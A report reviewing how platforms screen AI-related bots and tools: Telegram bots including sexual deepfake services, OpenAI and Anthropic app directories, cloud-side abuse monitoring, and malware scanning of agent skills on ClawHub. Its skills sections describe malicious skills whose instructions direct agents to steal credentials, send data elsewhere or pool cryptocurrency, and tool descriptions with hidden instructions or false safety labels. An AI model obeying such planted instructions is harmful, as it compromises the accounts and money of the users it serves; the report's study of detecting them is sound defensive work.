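Telegram has no complete public list of its bots, so Tsuchiya and colleagues looked for them in messages and bot directories. They started with channels from two older collections and followed links to others, gathering 809 million messages from about 106,000 channels and groups between May and August 2024. Some 492 million of the messages were not in the older collection that the researchers could compare with theirs. Links in the messages led to 23,886 bots, and five independent directories supplied another 8,185, for a total of 32,071.

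The researchers' software then sent each bot the standard commands "/start", which should bring up a welcome message, and "/help", which should list what the bot can do. It waited five seconds for an answer. Only 7,375 bots replied to either command, although 9,197 supplied a list of their commands when asked. The software didn't upload pictures, buy anything or hold a conversation.

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the bots into nine categories, based on each bot's name, description and replies, and on messages that mentioned it. Finance was by far the largest category, with 34% of the bots. About 5%, or 1,539 bots, were classed as "underground", which covers stolen data, hacking, phishing and adult content. Separately, 1,331 bots, or 4%, carried Telegram's own warning that many users had reported them as a scam or a fake. The two groups may overlap, so adding them together could overcount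 illicit bots.

Even the 5% is a rough estimate. The study compared GPT-4o's choices with human judgements on 100 bots and found substantial agreement, but only about one bot in that sample was underground, so the test is weak evidence of how accurately the model recognised illicit bots. The estimate may be too high because some adult bots may be legal, or too low because the study left out private channels, where illicit services are more likely to advertise, and Telegram may already have deleted many scam bots.

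Only 607 bots, about 2% of the total, mentioned AI in their descriptions. These included translation tools, language tutors and chatbots that offered friendship or emotional support. AI was more common among utility bots (10%) and underground bots (5%) than in other categories. Among 100 underground bots that the researchers examined closely, most of those dealing in adult content offered to undress people in photographs, swap faces or make other deepfakes. The data are more than two years old, and AI bots had been multiplying since early 2023, so the current share is probably higher.

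Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that moderators should pay more attention to bots because there are far fewer of them than users or channels. Registered bots were also scarce in *TeraGram* (2026), a separate collection of Telegram data, where they made up 0.4% of users and sent 0.14% of messages. Tsuchiya and colleagues recommend that Telegram lower the limit of 20 bots per person and freeze a developer's other bots when it flags one. They also suggest looking for copies, as 1,074 bots in their data shared an identical description with at least one other, and one bot appeared under 30 different usernames. Telegram could do all of this without seeing any developer's code, but freezing all of a developer's bots would sometimes punish someone over a false report.

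### Sexual deepfake bots

Telegram has hosted bots that make explicit deepfakes since at least 2020, when the researcher Henry Ajder identified one that had generated over 100,000 images, including some of minors, according to VICE's *‘Nudify’ Deepfake Bots on Telegram Are Up to 4 Million Monthly Users*. In 2024 WIRED found at least 50 bots that claimed to make explicit images or videos. The 4 million in VICE's headline is the sum of the user counts shown on the bots, so it counts a person once for each bot they used. Telegram removed 75 bots and channels after WIRED asked about them, Candid.Technology reported, but new ones quickly appeared.

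In January 2026 the Guardian identified at least 150 Telegram channels with AI-generated nudes of celebrities, influencers and ordinary women. This count isn't comparable with WIRED's number, because channels broadcast material to subscribers, while bots make images on request. A later WIRED count combined the two, finding more than 1.4 million accounts signed up to 39 deepfake bots and channels, according to Indicator's *Misleading video turns Italy PM into unlikely anti-American icon*. None of these figures shows whether the number of deepfake bots is rising or falling.

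Telegram's published figures don't show how many deepfake bots it removes, or how many people use one before it is removed. The company said that it bans deepfake pornography and removed nearly one million offending posts in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Millions use Telegram to create AI deepfake nudes as digital abuse escalates*. That number may actually refer to groups and channels blocked over child sexual abuse material. Telegram blocked 952,318 of those in 2025, out of 44 million groups and channels blocked altogether, as reported by Hüseynzadə (2026) in *Telegram blocked over 44 million groups and channels in 2025*. Its running total for 2026 has reached almost 25 million groups and channels, but the company gives no separate figure for bots.

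Individual cases suggest that some bots stay up too long. 404 Media's *100,000 People Are Using a Telegram Bot That Makes AI Cumshot Videos* described a bot with more than 150,000 monthly users that only made sexual videos of people without their consent. Telegram asked for the bot's name and removed it only after the article came out. Apple and Google reacted similarly to outside reports about nudify apps, but they had at least reviewed those apps beforehand.

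Demand for nudify bots also comes from groups that share real intimate images. The campaign group AI Forensics studied 16 Italian and Spanish groups and channels and found almost 25,000 active users in six weeks, according to The Star's *Researchers unmask trade in nude images on Telegram* (2026). The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* reported that nudify bots were among the services members most wanted.

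*Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, by Jarvis of the Centre for Information Resilience, describes how the bots operate. The Centre spent two weeks in June 2026 examining their menus, payment pages and advertisements without uploading any photographs. Several bots gave new users free credits and rewarded them for inviting friends. The image generator and the controlling code were often hosted elsewhere, and some operators seemed to be resellers who passed requests on to a larger service. Operators could therefore replace a banned bot quickly, sometimes giving the new one the next number in its name. Many of the related websites were inaccessible in the UK without a VPN, but the Telegram bots worked there without one.

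### Ofcom's investigation of Telegram

On 21 April 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into Telegram over child sexual abuse material, after receiving evidence from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and assessing the service itself. The investigation does not cover bots as such or deepfakes of adults.

Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Telegram* (2026) is based on section 10 of the Online Safety Act 2023. Since 17 March 2025, that section has required services where users share content to have proportionate systems for preventing people from encountering child abuse material, to reduce the risk that offenders will use the services, and to take the material down swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom is examining Telegram's systems rather than the admission of individual bots, though a bot that supplied child abuse images would presumably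 matter to the case as one of the ways people obtain them on Telegram.

If Ofcom thinks Telegram has broken the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. It can then order changes and fine the company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. For the worst breaches, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the service, or internet providers to block it. The investigation was still open in June 2026, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced a decision since.

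A separate effort covers deepfakes of adults. In September 2026 Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Jarvis notes that Ofcom has recommended hash-matching for some services. Hash-matching could slow the sharing of a fake nude once someone has reported it, but a bot could still make another.

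## How do AI companies check the apps and custom assistants inside their own products?

OpenAI can see the instructions behind a companion bot built inside ChatGPT as a *custom GPT*, which Telegram can't do for the bots on its platform, because OpenAI stores the instructions and runs the model that follows them. It sees less of a *ChatGPT app*, because the app connects ChatGPT to software on the developer's own server. Cloud companies such as Amazon, which run models for other firms' agents, can filter every request the agents send to those models, wherever the public finds the agents.

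### What OpenAI can inspect

A developer makes a custom GPT by writing instructions in ordinary language and can also upload reference documents. OpenAI adds the instructions to every conversation, and one of its standard models writes the replies. Unless the custom GPT also uses outside services, OpenAI holds everything that makes it different from ordinary ChatGPT.

Developers connect custom GPTs to outside services through *Actions*, which send requests to another company's server. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service*, checked the 500 custom GPTs with the most conversations and found that most (409) used no outside service, 79 used one and 12 used more.

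A ChatGPT app relies on the developer's server for its main functions. The server gives ChatGPT a set of *tools* for tasks such as searching for apartments or ordering groceries. Each tool's definition includes a name, a description and a list of the information it needs, which ChatGPT uses to decide when to call the tool. OpenAI keeps a copy of these definitions but not of the code that runs the tools, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*.

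Suppose a developer wants a companion to make users feel guilty whenever they say goodbye. In a custom GPT, the developer would normally put this in the instructions, where OpenAI could find it before anyone used the companion. In an app, the developer's server could write the guilt-inducing message, and OpenAI would see only that message.

### Tests of custom GPTs in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI reviewed custom GPTs with automated and manual checks before they appeared in its GPT Store. Outside researchers still found many that seemed to break the company's rules.

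In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025) studied 119,274 custom GPTs and the 4,592 Actions in them, collected in May 2024. Nearly all came from unofficial lists, because OpenAI offered no way to download its catalogue. The researchers used a language model to identify what information each Action requested, then compared this with the Action's privacy policy. One policy mentioned only names and mailing addresses, but the Action also asked for an email address.

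Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. Some requested passwords and other security credentials, which OpenAI prohibited. The study doesn't show that developers misused the data, because it examined only what Actions requested. But OpenAI already had the specifications containing these requests and could have searched them in the same way.

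In 2025, Yan and colleagues checked whether the services used by a sample of popular custom GPTs had working privacy-policy links. The services were at 109 web domains, and only 92 of these did. One developer had left in a placeholder address. OpenAI required the link but evidently didn't always check where it led.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested whether custom GPTs' answers followed OpenAI's rules. They searched the GPT Store for terms such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", which relate to the rules on romantic companionship, privacy and academic dishonesty. GPT-4o wrote five direct requests to suit each custom GPT's description, then judged the answers. A custom GPT failed if any answer broke the rules.

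Of the 782 custom GPTs tested, 459 (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs. These rates don't describe the GPT Store as a whole, because the researchers chose search terms likely to turn up violations.

The judge was fairly reliable on direct requests, closely matching a person's verdicts on 40 test answers. Deciding what should count as a violation is harder. OpenAI banned custom GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", while the researchers' more detailed version also covered romantic role-play and sustained affectionate language. The exact definition matters little for a custom GPT that advertises itself as a girlfriend but more for academic ones, since someone who asks for an essay may not intend to hand it in as their own.

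Rodriguez and colleagues also sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT. For 93% of the 688 sets they could repeat, GPT-4 got the same verdict as the custom GPT. One popular custom GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a university essay on request, as the underlying model would have done. Removing such custom GPTs one at a time wouldn't achieve much. OpenAI would have to change the model or accept that its rule prohibits something its own product does. Some violations by romantic custom GPTs were more deliberate, such as explicit romantic personas and links to similar chatbots elsewhere. OpenAI could have found many of these by searching for "girlfriend".

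The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. OpenAI replied five days later, telling them to report each custom GPT separately through a public form, which they considered unfeasible. Two weeks after that exchange, seven of the reported custom GPTs had disappeared. Cost doesn't explain the lack of testing. The researchers spent $10.06 on model fees to test all 782 custom GPTs, or just over a cent each. They estimated that five minutes of a human reviewer's time would cost about $1.25.

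### From custom GPTs to plugins

These results are now mostly of historical interest because OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. By August 2026 people with personal ChatGPT accounts could no longer create or publish them, according to an OpenAI help article quoted in the forum post *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for existing GPTs, with later dates for some organisations. OpenAI is encouraging creators to move to *plugins*, which can combine instructions, reference files and connections to developers' servers.

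Plugins grew out of ChatGPT apps, which OpenAI opened to outside developers on 17 December 2025. Developers must now verify their identity, or their company's, before submitting. They enter their server's address, and OpenAI scans the server and copies its tool definitions. They also supply a description, a privacy policy, a list of countries, and test requests with the expected answers. If the service needs a login, they must provide a demonstration account with sample data.

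OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* address several of the problems that researchers found in custom GPTs. The privacy policy must state what personal data the developer collects, why, who receives it and how long the developer keeps it. Plugins may not collect passwords, payment card details, government identity numbers or protected health information, and their tools may not request the full conversation history. OpenAI says a common reason for rejection is returning personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention. Reviewers therefore apparently compare the policy with the data the tools return, a check that most Actions would have failed in 2024.

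OpenAI requires every plugin to be suitable for users aged 13 to 17, at least until it introduces age checks for adult material. This rules out sexually explicit companions. Plugins also can't carry advertisements or sell subscriptions or other digital goods, so a developer would find it hard to make money from a companion there.

Some rules are specific to AI assistants. ChatGPT uses tool descriptions to choose between tools, so a dishonest developer could write one that instructs the model to ignore competitors. The guidelines ban this, along with hidden or encoded instructions. Developers must also label each tool to show whether it only reads information, whether it could do something irreversible and whether it reaches the public internet. ChatGPT's safeguards use these labels, so a false one could make a dangerous tool look harmless.

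Accurate labels matter because some plugins can do a lot of damage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plugins* directory included Termalin, which lets ChatGPT run commands on a user's own servers, change their settings and install software. According to its listing, users can restrict it to read-only access or to a set of approved commands. Termalin appears to enforce these limits itself, so users have to trust Termalin's developer as well as OpenAI.

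OpenAI says it "may" perform automated scans or manual reviews, so it doesn't promise that a person will try every plugin. Two of the four common reasons it lists for rejection concern whether the plugin works: the reviewer couldn't connect or log in, or a test request gave the wrong answer. Developers write these test requests themselves. The requests are good for catching broken software, but a dishonest developer would choose ones that the plugin handles well.

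### Consent, changes and removal

When a user connects an app, ChatGPT lists the types of data it may share with the developer and provides the privacy policy. The user can disconnect the app at any time, which immediately ends its access, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Disconnecting doesn't retrieve data the developer has already received.

OpenAI partly addresses the bait-and-switch problem that Apple faced with nudify apps. It periodically fetches the tool definitions from each developer's server and compares them with the published ones. Users can't access a new tool until it passes automated checks, and if a developer changes an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes. A developer who moves the server to a different domain must make a new submission.

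But a developer can change what the server does without changing any definitions, and the new behaviour takes effect at once. A recipe tool could pass review, keep its name and description, and later start adding advertisements to its answers. OpenAI could test for this, since the answers pass through its systems. It also investigates reports from users, but users may not notice that an answer has changed.

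OpenAI can remove any plugin at any time, without notice. Developers can appeal by replying to the decision email, but some say these emails explain too little. On OpenAI's forum, _millie.on asked where to find the reason in *App rejected after a month with no explanation*. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, another developer reported several identical rejections for failed tests, with no sign of testing in the server's logs. It's hard to tell how typical these complaints are, because OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many plugins it rejects or removes.

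Until recently, the directory's layout limited the harm a bad app could do. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported that there were more than 300 apps by March 2026, but that users had trouble finding them. OpenAI features only a few on the directory's main pages, and users have to search for the rest or follow a direct link. Сизов (2026) writes in the Ukrainian news report *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* that ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, will start suggesting apps during conversations. A bad app that passed review by mistake could then reach people who never looked for one.

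### Anthropic's directory

Anthropic runs a similar directory for its assistant, Claude, and calls the listed servers *connectors*. Like OpenAI, it requires developers to provide a privacy policy and a test account, and it bars them from using hidden instructions or interfering with other tools. It also bans connectors from searching Claude's memory or a user's past chats.

Anthropic excludes some categories altogether, including connectors that transfer money and most connectors that generate images, video or audio with AI. This should keep nudify tools out without anyone having to test each image generator's filter, as Apple and Google would have to. It also keeps out honest developers of image generators.

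Companies differ mainly in who checks a submission. Anthropic scans each connector automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. Human reviewers test every tool only if the connector moves up to "Verified", and an automatic assessment selects candidates for this by how useful they are to Claude's users. Usefulness is an odd basis for choosing what people review, because an obscure connector that handles private medical records may deserve a closer look than a popular one for checking the weather.

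Anthropic tells users that its label has limits: "Verification isn't a security audit." Under its developer terms, Anthropic may test listed software at any time but has no obligation to monitor it. It has the data to do so, because it records what Claude sends to each tool and what the tool returns.

In April 2026, Anthropic still described the directory on a help page as a list of servers it had reviewed, and warned that it had too many submissions to answer them all. Automatic listing presumably shortened the queue. On the same page, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections to missing tool labels. Such figures are rarely published, but without the total number of submissions, this one doesn't show how strict the review was.

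A connector may stay in use after it is removed from the directory. Paying customers can connect Claude to unlisted servers, so unless Anthropic also blocks the server, its developer could ask them to connect that way. Disconnecting a connector deletes Anthropic's copy of the access token, the digital key that lets Claude into a user's account with the service, but the token stays valid on the developer's side until it expires.

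### Cloud marketplaces

Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which Google now documents as part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, offer models from several companies. A developer chooses a model and pays the cloud company to run it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which operates Bedrock, runs the models in accounts that the model providers can't access. The cloud company doesn't list the developer's agent publicly, but the agent can't reply unless the cloud company runs the model.

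When a user writes to a Telegram companion that uses a model on Bedrock, the developer's server adds some of the earlier conversation and the companion's instructions, which Telegram doesn't receive, then sends everything to AWS. AWS can scan this text before the model answers, and scan the answer before it goes back. Unlike delisting, suspending the developer's AWS account stops the companion from replying on Telegram and in its mobile apps, including copies people have already installed, at least until the developer finds another model.

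Filtering requests also helps when a developer has tampered with the model. Ansari observes that further training can remove a model's own safeguards but leave controls outside the model in place. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described classifiers that AWS could run even on models that customers had retrained. These programs estimate whether a text is harmful and in what way. They are separate from Bedrock's Guardrails, optional filters that developers set up for their own products.

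A cloud company knows its customer, the developer, but usually not the person typing, so it may be unable to tell whether an AI companion is flirting with an adult or a 14-year-old. Ansari points out that checking customers is harder for cloud companies like this than for companies that rent out computers to train models, because software sends huge numbers of small requests.

More effective monitoring has meant less privacy. In April, AWS said its abuse detection was fully automated, stored no prompts or answers, and involved no human review. By November that was no longer true for some of the most capable models.

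| Models, November 2026 | What the cloud company keeps | For how long | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Requests and answers that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Claude Fable models on Bedrock | All requests and answers | Up to 30 days | Automated systems; AWS staff if flagged |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Flagged requests | Up to 90 days | Google staff |
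| "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Google Cloud | All requests and answers | Up to 30 days | Automated systems run by Google and the model provider; Google staff if flagged |

AWS's *Data retention* says that customers can use Claude Fable models only if they switch on a setting that permits human review, which the model provider requires. AWS doesn't share the stored conversations with Anthropic, but Google Cloud requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 to allow sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

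The person talking to the companion makes no such choice. They may have told it about an illness or an affair without knowing that a cloud company was involved, let alone that an employee there might read the conversation. Ansari notes that monitoring each request affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a model's training does not, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology.

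Some customers can avoid the monitoring. AWS exempts certain businesses from storage for Claude Fable until the end of 2026, and Google by default doesn't log flagged requests from customers who have signed a separate master agreement. These exceptions are reasonable because a hospital or law firm may be unable to let outsiders store its records, but they also reduce the host's ability to investigate these customers.

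Filtering every request also makes it harder for a cloud company to stay out of disputes about harm. AWS holds its customers responsible for everything they and their users send to Bedrock and for what the models produce. A company whose staff read flagged conversations will find that position harder to defend than one that only rents out computers. If a reviewer sees a companion chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm and does nothing, AWS would have difficulty claiming it didn't know.

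Enforcing the rules too strictly also does harm. AWS emails customers about suspected violations and may suspend those who don't reply. A developer who misses the email could lose access to the model, and everyone who uses the companion would lose it too, including people whose conversations broke no rules.

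## How well do open registries screen skills for AI agents?

Open registries rely mainly on automated scanners to find harmful skills. ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent, is the best-documented case. At the start of 2026 it listed new skills with little screening, and by June it was running three scanners on them. Researchers have kept finding malicious skills that passed screening. The scanners also flag thousands of skills that are probably harmless, and they seldom flag the same skills as one another.

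### What a skill contains

A skill contains written instructions and may also include scripts, templates or reference documents, but many skills have no code. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills for *Context Matters* and found scripts in 44% of those on ClawHub and in 12% to 16% of those from three other sources.

Suppose a skill tells an agent to summarise the day's emails and send the summary to a certain address. Antivirus software mostly looks for known malicious files, so it wouldn't flag that instruction. Without knowing whose address it is, a person reading the instruction couldn't tell whether it is a useful feature or a way for the publisher to steal the user's information.

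A warning that a skill sends data elsewhere is often ambiguous, because some legitimate skills, such as one that delivers email summaries, have to send data. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied the scan results for 67,453 ClawHub skills. One scanner gave this warning to 1,196 skills that ClawHub judged clean and 996 that it judged suspicious.

A bad skill can also do more damage than most bad software, because it works through an agent that already has the user's permissions. The researcher Ian Ahl, quoted in The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, compares skills with browser extensions, which run with some isolation from the rest of the computer. A malicious skill may compromise every account the agent can log in to, whereas a malicious extension compromises one system. OpenClaw could confine an agent to a sealed-off environment, but in February 2026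 users had to turn this on themselves. A companion chatbot published as a skill could therefore search the user's email without asking if the agent already had access, which a companion app on a phone could not do.

### The February 2026 audit

At first, anyone with a GitHub account could add a skill to ClawHub. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and identified 341 (12%) as malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the analysis, and a researcher checked every finding.

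Most of them posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, which tricked people into installing software that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. These skills used nearly identical tactics, so there were probably few attackers behind the malicious listings. By 16 February ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824.

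In a study by the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026, *Technical Report*) confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious. Eight were still available on ClawHub when Snyk published the results on 5 February.

### How ClawHub screens skills

Later in February, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would scan every skill with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files for malware. As announced, the process had five steps:

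1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one archive and computes its hash, or digital fingerprint.
2. It looks up the fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal's AI tool has already analysed an identical archive, ClawHub uses that result.
3. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the archive. The AI tool, Code Insight, reads the instructions and any scripts and describes what they do, such as running downloaded code, opening sensitive data or pushing the agent into unsafe behaviour.
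4. ClawHub approves the skill automatically if the verdict is benign, attaches a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious.
5. ClawHub scans all active skills again every day.

The fingerprint catches exact copies of known malware with little computation, and the AI analysis extends the check to new skills and plain-language instructions. But no person reviews a skill before ClawHub approves it, and people can still download one marked as suspicious. The daily scan helps when a publisher changes a skill or VirusTotal identifies new malware, but it can't inspect material that a skill later fetches from a website. A similar weakness let developers hide deepfake tools in approved phone apps. OpenClaw said that the scans were "not a silver bullet" and that a carefully worded malicious instruction could get through.

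In June, OpenClaw added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risks in a skill's instructions, such as excessive permissions or behaviour that the description doesn't mention. A program called ClawScan now rates each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. It bases this verdict on the skill's origin, its moderation history, and the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a third scanner that searches for risky patterns in code and text. In Koc and colleagues' data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of these verdicts.

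After publication, users can report a skill, and OpenClaw may hide it, block downloads or ban the publisher. Under its rules, a warning signal "does not prove abuse by itself" but helps decide what needs review. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* also promises publishers a way to recover from false alarms.

Websites that host AI models, such as Hugging Face, faced a similar problem earlier. When Gorwa and Veale's study first appeared in 2023, these hosts were experimenting with licences that restricted use, limits on who could download a model, automated moderation and public discussion of policy. Civitai, a site for image-generating models, allowed models that imitated real people but prohibited sexual images of them, a distinction that is hard to enforce once someone has downloaded the model. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. Hugging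 Face now checks files against VirusTotal's database, according to OpenClaw. These checks can find known malware, but they don't show what pictures or text a model will produce.

### Malicious skills that passed

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when ClawHub's main checks were VirusTotal and ClawScan. It found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed password-stealing software and closely resembled the skills in the February campaign. A third carried malware that another security firm had publicly reported in March, yet people could still download the skill in mid-May.

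The other two made money for their publishers in less familiar ways. One gave financial advice but always recommended products through links that paid the publisher. The other had users' agents pool cryptocurrency to inflate the price of a token that the publisher could buy cheaply first. A scanner designed to detect password theft would be unlikely to flag either. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

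The five skills Unit 42 identified are a small fraction of the tens of thousands in the registry, but Unit 42 did not report how many it had examined, so its findings can't show how often ClawHub's screening fails. The two skills that resembled the February campaign are the most worrying, because ClawHub had introduced the screening in response to that campaign.

In August 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs described later attacks in which attackers cloned legitimate skills and then added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of cloned skills had 1.7 million downloads. This figure may overstate the number of victims, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts.

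In November another firm, AIR Security, reported fake "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents that installed a password stealer on Windows. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one was still available through skills.sh, a much larger registry, where it had passed three security checks. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the original account was gone but 487 public code repositories still carried the malicious files.

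Skills.sh had less control over its listings than ClawHub because it linked to skills on GitHub instead of storing its own copies. On skills.sh and a smaller registry, SkillsDirectory, Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories. Someone could have taken over these repositories and replaced the skills, so the researchers reserved the account names. They also advised the registries to distribute skills directly, as ClawHub does.

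### How often scanners agree

Three studies compared what different scanners flagged among the same skills. The third, *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), examined how ClawHub governed its registry as it grew. In the table, a flag means that a scanner classified a skill as suspicious, malicious or otherwise unsafe, not that anyone confirmed it was harmful.

| | Holzbauer and colleagues | Koc and colleagues | Xiong and Zhang |
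|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | skills.sh, March 2026 | ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | ClawHub, 22 June 2026 |
| Skills compared | 27,111 | 67,453 | 61,990 |
| Scanners | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Flagged by at least one | 8,402 (31%) | 35,600 (53%) | 24,148 (39%) |
| Flagged by only one | 6,032 | 29,153 | Not reported |
| Flagged by all | 33 | 468 | 446 |

On skills.sh, 72% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. In the May data from ClawHub the figure was 82%.

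The scanners disagree in large part because they look for different things. VirusTotal mainly examines the files that come with a skill, while SkillSpector examines the instructions and the powers they give an agent. In the May data, VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of the 25,504 skills it judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. A registry that used only one of these scanners would miss most of the skills in one of these two groups.

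These figures don't show which scanner was right. ClawScan had the scanners' results when it reached its verdicts, and no person checked the verdicts for this dataset. Most of the researchers also worked for either the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA. They disclosed these limits and described their work as a study of disagreement, not of how many skills are malicious.

Scanners can also describe the same problem differently. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that creates voice messages and passes a secret access token to a script. Snyk's scanner rated the handling of the token a high risk and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector flagged the lack of a user warning but passed the skill. Two other scanners also passed it and reported no problem with the token.

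Gao and colleagues translated four scanners' categories into a common list of ways a skill could do harm, to separate differences in wording from differences in substance. They then compared the scanners' reports on 386 skills. About 80% of the potential harms appeared in only one scanner's reports. Some of the disagreement was still about labels, because two scanners could put the same command in different categories. They also warn that several clean results are not independent proof of safety, since scanners that look for similar things may all miss the same threat.

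### How much scanners catch

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers read 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 had a definite problem that deserved human review. This standard covers more than malicious skills, because it includes privacy or financial risks the publisher may not have intended.

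The scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the problem skills, VirusTotal caught 25%, and the pattern scanner caught 22%. About a quarter of the skills that no scanner flagged also had a problem, by the reviewers' standard. These percentages come from a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so they may not hold for the whole registry. They still give good reason to doubt that a skill is free of problems when no scanner flags it.

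*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 91 malicious skills and 50 harmless ones. VirusTotal caught none of the malicious skills, four other scanners caught between 26 and 50, and the best caught 80. Each scanner wrongly flagged between zero and seven of the harmless skills. The researchers made 81 of the malicious skills by altering popular ones, so VirusTotal would have had no record of them. They also designed the best scanner, which might do less well on attacks that others devised.

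### Why the published shares differ

Security companies and researchers have published very different estimates of how many skills are malicious. The Bitdefender figure below comes from Unit 42's account of research by Bitdefender, a security company.

| Share | What it counts | Skills examined |
|---|---|---|
| About 17% | Skills that Bitdefender said carried malicious code or instructions | An early sample of OpenClaw skills |
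| 12% | Skills that Koi judged malicious | All 2,857 on ClawHub in early February 2026 |
| 1.9% | Skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious by hand | 3,984 ever on ClawHub by 3 February |
| 13.4% | Skills in which Snyk's scanner found a "critical" issue | The same 3,984 |
| 46.8% | Skills that ClawHub's scanners had marked as suspicious | ClawHub in March |
| 0.3% | Skills that ClawScan judged malicious | 67,453 on ClawHub on 31 May |
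| 0.52% | Flagged skills in repositories that still looked suspicious after a closer check | 2,887 cases from sources other than ClawHub |

Snyk's two figures use different definitions. The 1.9% covers only skills that a person had confirmed as malicious. Snyk hadn't had time to check everything its scanner flagged, so the true share was probably higher. The 13.4% includes skills with risky features that a careless but honest developer might have added, so reporting it as the share of malicious skills would greatly overstate what Snyk found.

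Even ClawHub's final verdicts cover different kinds of behaviour. ClawScan judged one skill malicious because it openly promoted ways to get past websites' defences against bots, although it might not harm the person who installed it. It judged another skill, a tool for controlling a television, suspicious because the description didn't make clear that it could also take commands through Telegram. That skill's publisher was a known OpenClaw maintainer, and Koc and colleagues saw no sign of malice.

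Shares also change over time. Koi's audit came before ClawHub removed the February campaign's skills, while the 0.3% comes from a much larger registry after months of screening. In March, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, VirusTotal's results counted against 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. At the end of May, the share was 8%. Newer skills may have been safer, but a drop that large probably also reflects a change in what ClawHub treated as a warning from VirusTotal.

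The 0.52% is a share of skills that scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. Holzbauer and colleagues started with skills that two scanners had both rated as risky, then asked a language model whether each one fitted the software project around it. For example, a skill that reads a project's database files might look dangerous in isolation but make sense for a database tool. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases remained suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 repositories from the flagged set and judged all of them benign.

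This suggests scanners raise many false alarms when they examine a skill without its context. The extra check cost about one cent per skill, so registries could afford it. But the check depends on reputable projects being unlikely to contain malicious skills. In the campaign AIR Security reported, the attacker used a stolen access token to put malicious files in 20 genuine developers' repositories.

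The companies that publish high figures often sell protection against malicious skills, as Koi and Snyk do, which gives them some reason to lead with the largest number they can defend. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and Koi published a full list of the skills it had identified.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose 2% of a registry's 10,000 skills are malicious, and its scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 180 malicious skills and 490 others. These assumed rates are close to the best result in the AgentTrap test, where the scanner caught 88% and wrongly flagged 4%.

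The registry has 200 malicious skills, and the scanner catches 180 of them, or 90%. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless skills, or 5%. Only about 27% of its 670 alarms are therefore correct. The registry has 49 harmless skills for every malicious one, so even a 5% error rate among harmless skills produces more false alarms than correct ones.

The general formula for the share of alarms that are right is

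*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

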